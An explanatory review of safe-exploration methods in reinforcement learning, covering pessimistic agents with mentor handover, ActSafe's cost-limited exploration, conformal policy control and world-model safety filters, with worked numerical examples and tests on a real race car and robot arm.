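A curious agent treats uncertainty as a reason to try something. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that treats it as a reason for caution. The agent selects its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across those models.

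Suppose a lever is worth 0.5 for certain, and the agent has three models of an untested button:

| Probability of the model | Value of pressing the button |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0 |

The button is worth about 0.86 on average. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps only the first two models. The button's worst case is then 0.6, so the agent presses it. With β = 0.99, the agent must also include the third model, so it pulls the lever.

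Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. For any such event, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can count against this model, so the agent always keeps considering it if β, the agent's level of pessimism, is close enough to 1. The agent therefore expects no reward from causing the event, so it does something else, or hands over to a mentor if every action looks worthless.

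The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the relative probability of the model that predicts disaster. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Complicated events generally have a smaller c and need even more pessimism. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events, and no computer could run it except with very simple models.

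*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect more simply. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible. Suppose L is 100 and familiar behaviour earns 0.9. Even if a new plan would otherwise earn the full 1, the agent rejects it if it thinks the chance of −100 is more than about 0.1%. A mentor takes over at random times and whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below.

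A proof shows that the agent does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps in the long run, and that any simple event it causes is one a mentor caused first. But the long run can be very long. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the proof has the mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and still about a quarter of the time after a billion.

### Curiosity within a cost limit

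These pessimistic agents leave exploration to others. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent explore for itself but restricts where it can go. The agent learns a model of how the world responds and earns reward for visiting places where the model is uncertain. It may choose only policies whose expected cost stays within a limit, even under the most pessimistic model that still fits the data.

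Suppose a delivery robot may cause at most $10 of damage per trip on average, and has three routes to choose from.

| Route | Predicted damage | Uncertainty margin | Pessimistic damage | Reward for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved road | $2 | $1 | $3 | 1 |
| Gravel track | $5 | $3 | $8 | 4 |
| Narrow bridge | $4 | $9 | $13 | 10 |

A robot that always chose the most uncertain route would cross the bridge. So would one that checked only the predicted damage, since $4 is below the limit. ActSafe takes the gravel track, the most informative route whose worst-case damage is within the limit. If the robot learns enough about its steering on gravel to reduce the bridge's margin to $5, the pessimistic damage there falls to $9 and it may cross. If it learns nothing about bridges from driving on gravel, it may never explore the other side.

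As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. The proof assumes a known cost function, at least one safe policy to start with, a model whose error margins contain the truth, and a world that responds smoothly to small changes. The limit applies to average damage, so a route with a 5% risk of $100 damage and no other danger would pass with an expected damage of $5.

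In two simple control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe committed no safety violations while exploring. A version that relied on the average prediction broke the safety limit, as did an agent that ignored safety. ActSafe's caution lowered its final score. For tasks with camera images, it used ensemble disagreement to measure uncertainty and broke the limit much less than earlier methods. But it first trained for 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count, because an untrained neural network can't predict what is safe. For a real robot, those steps would need close supervision or a good simulator.

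*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data that a safe policy has already collected to estimate the risk of a new policy, then uses that estimate to decide how far the agent may depart from the safe one. It makes the estimate by reweighting each recorded action according to how much more often the new policy would take it. The estimate can't account for the danger of actions the safe policy never takes.

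### Learning on a real race car

Two newer methods have driven a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting tyres. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples several possible models and requires a policy to stay within the safety limit in every one. It also requires the agent to visit enough uncertain places while pursuing its task, instead of rewarding it for each visit. If the best policy for the task already does this, the agent doesn't explore any further. On the pendulum task, this method learned faster than ActSafe, which spends its first episodes only exploring. After first training on recorded drives, the car improved further in a test with three runs and stayed within its limit, whereas a version that used only the average prediction had more collisions.

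In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a cautious policy ready to take over. Before each action, their agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 3. An estimate of 5 would put the total over the limit, so the cautious policy would take over immediately.

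The agent can still take risks inside its world model, where it trains. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. This gives the agent an incentive to find safe behaviour that earns more. The car started with a policy from a physics simulator. Over five runs, it roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout training.

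This is encouraging evidence that an agent can learn safely on real hardware, but both methods work in short episodes, so the car has to return to the start after each attempt. Hitting a tyre is also a mild accident, and the designers knew beforehand that it was the one to avoid.

### When imagination is wrong

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots that follow spoken or written instructions using camera images, and it moves the risky part of their learning into a world model. The robot learns from imagined attempts what makes progress and what is unsafe, so nobody has to write a safety function by hand. The method had the best average results in the paper's tests on a real robot. But the robot learns something useful from an imagined accident only if the world model predicts the accident correctly.

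*When World Models Lie* (2026) studies what happens when the world model is wrong. In its example, a simulated robot arm handles a vase, and a safety filter takes control when the model predicts danger. Although the model had trained on 3,000 recordings, including 1,286 failures, an existing filter called LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. Another filter, UNISafe, often drove the arm into unfamiliar situations from which it couldn't recover.

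The paper's method measures the world model's prediction error while the robot works and makes the filter more cautious in response, so that the filter intervenes early enough to save the vase.
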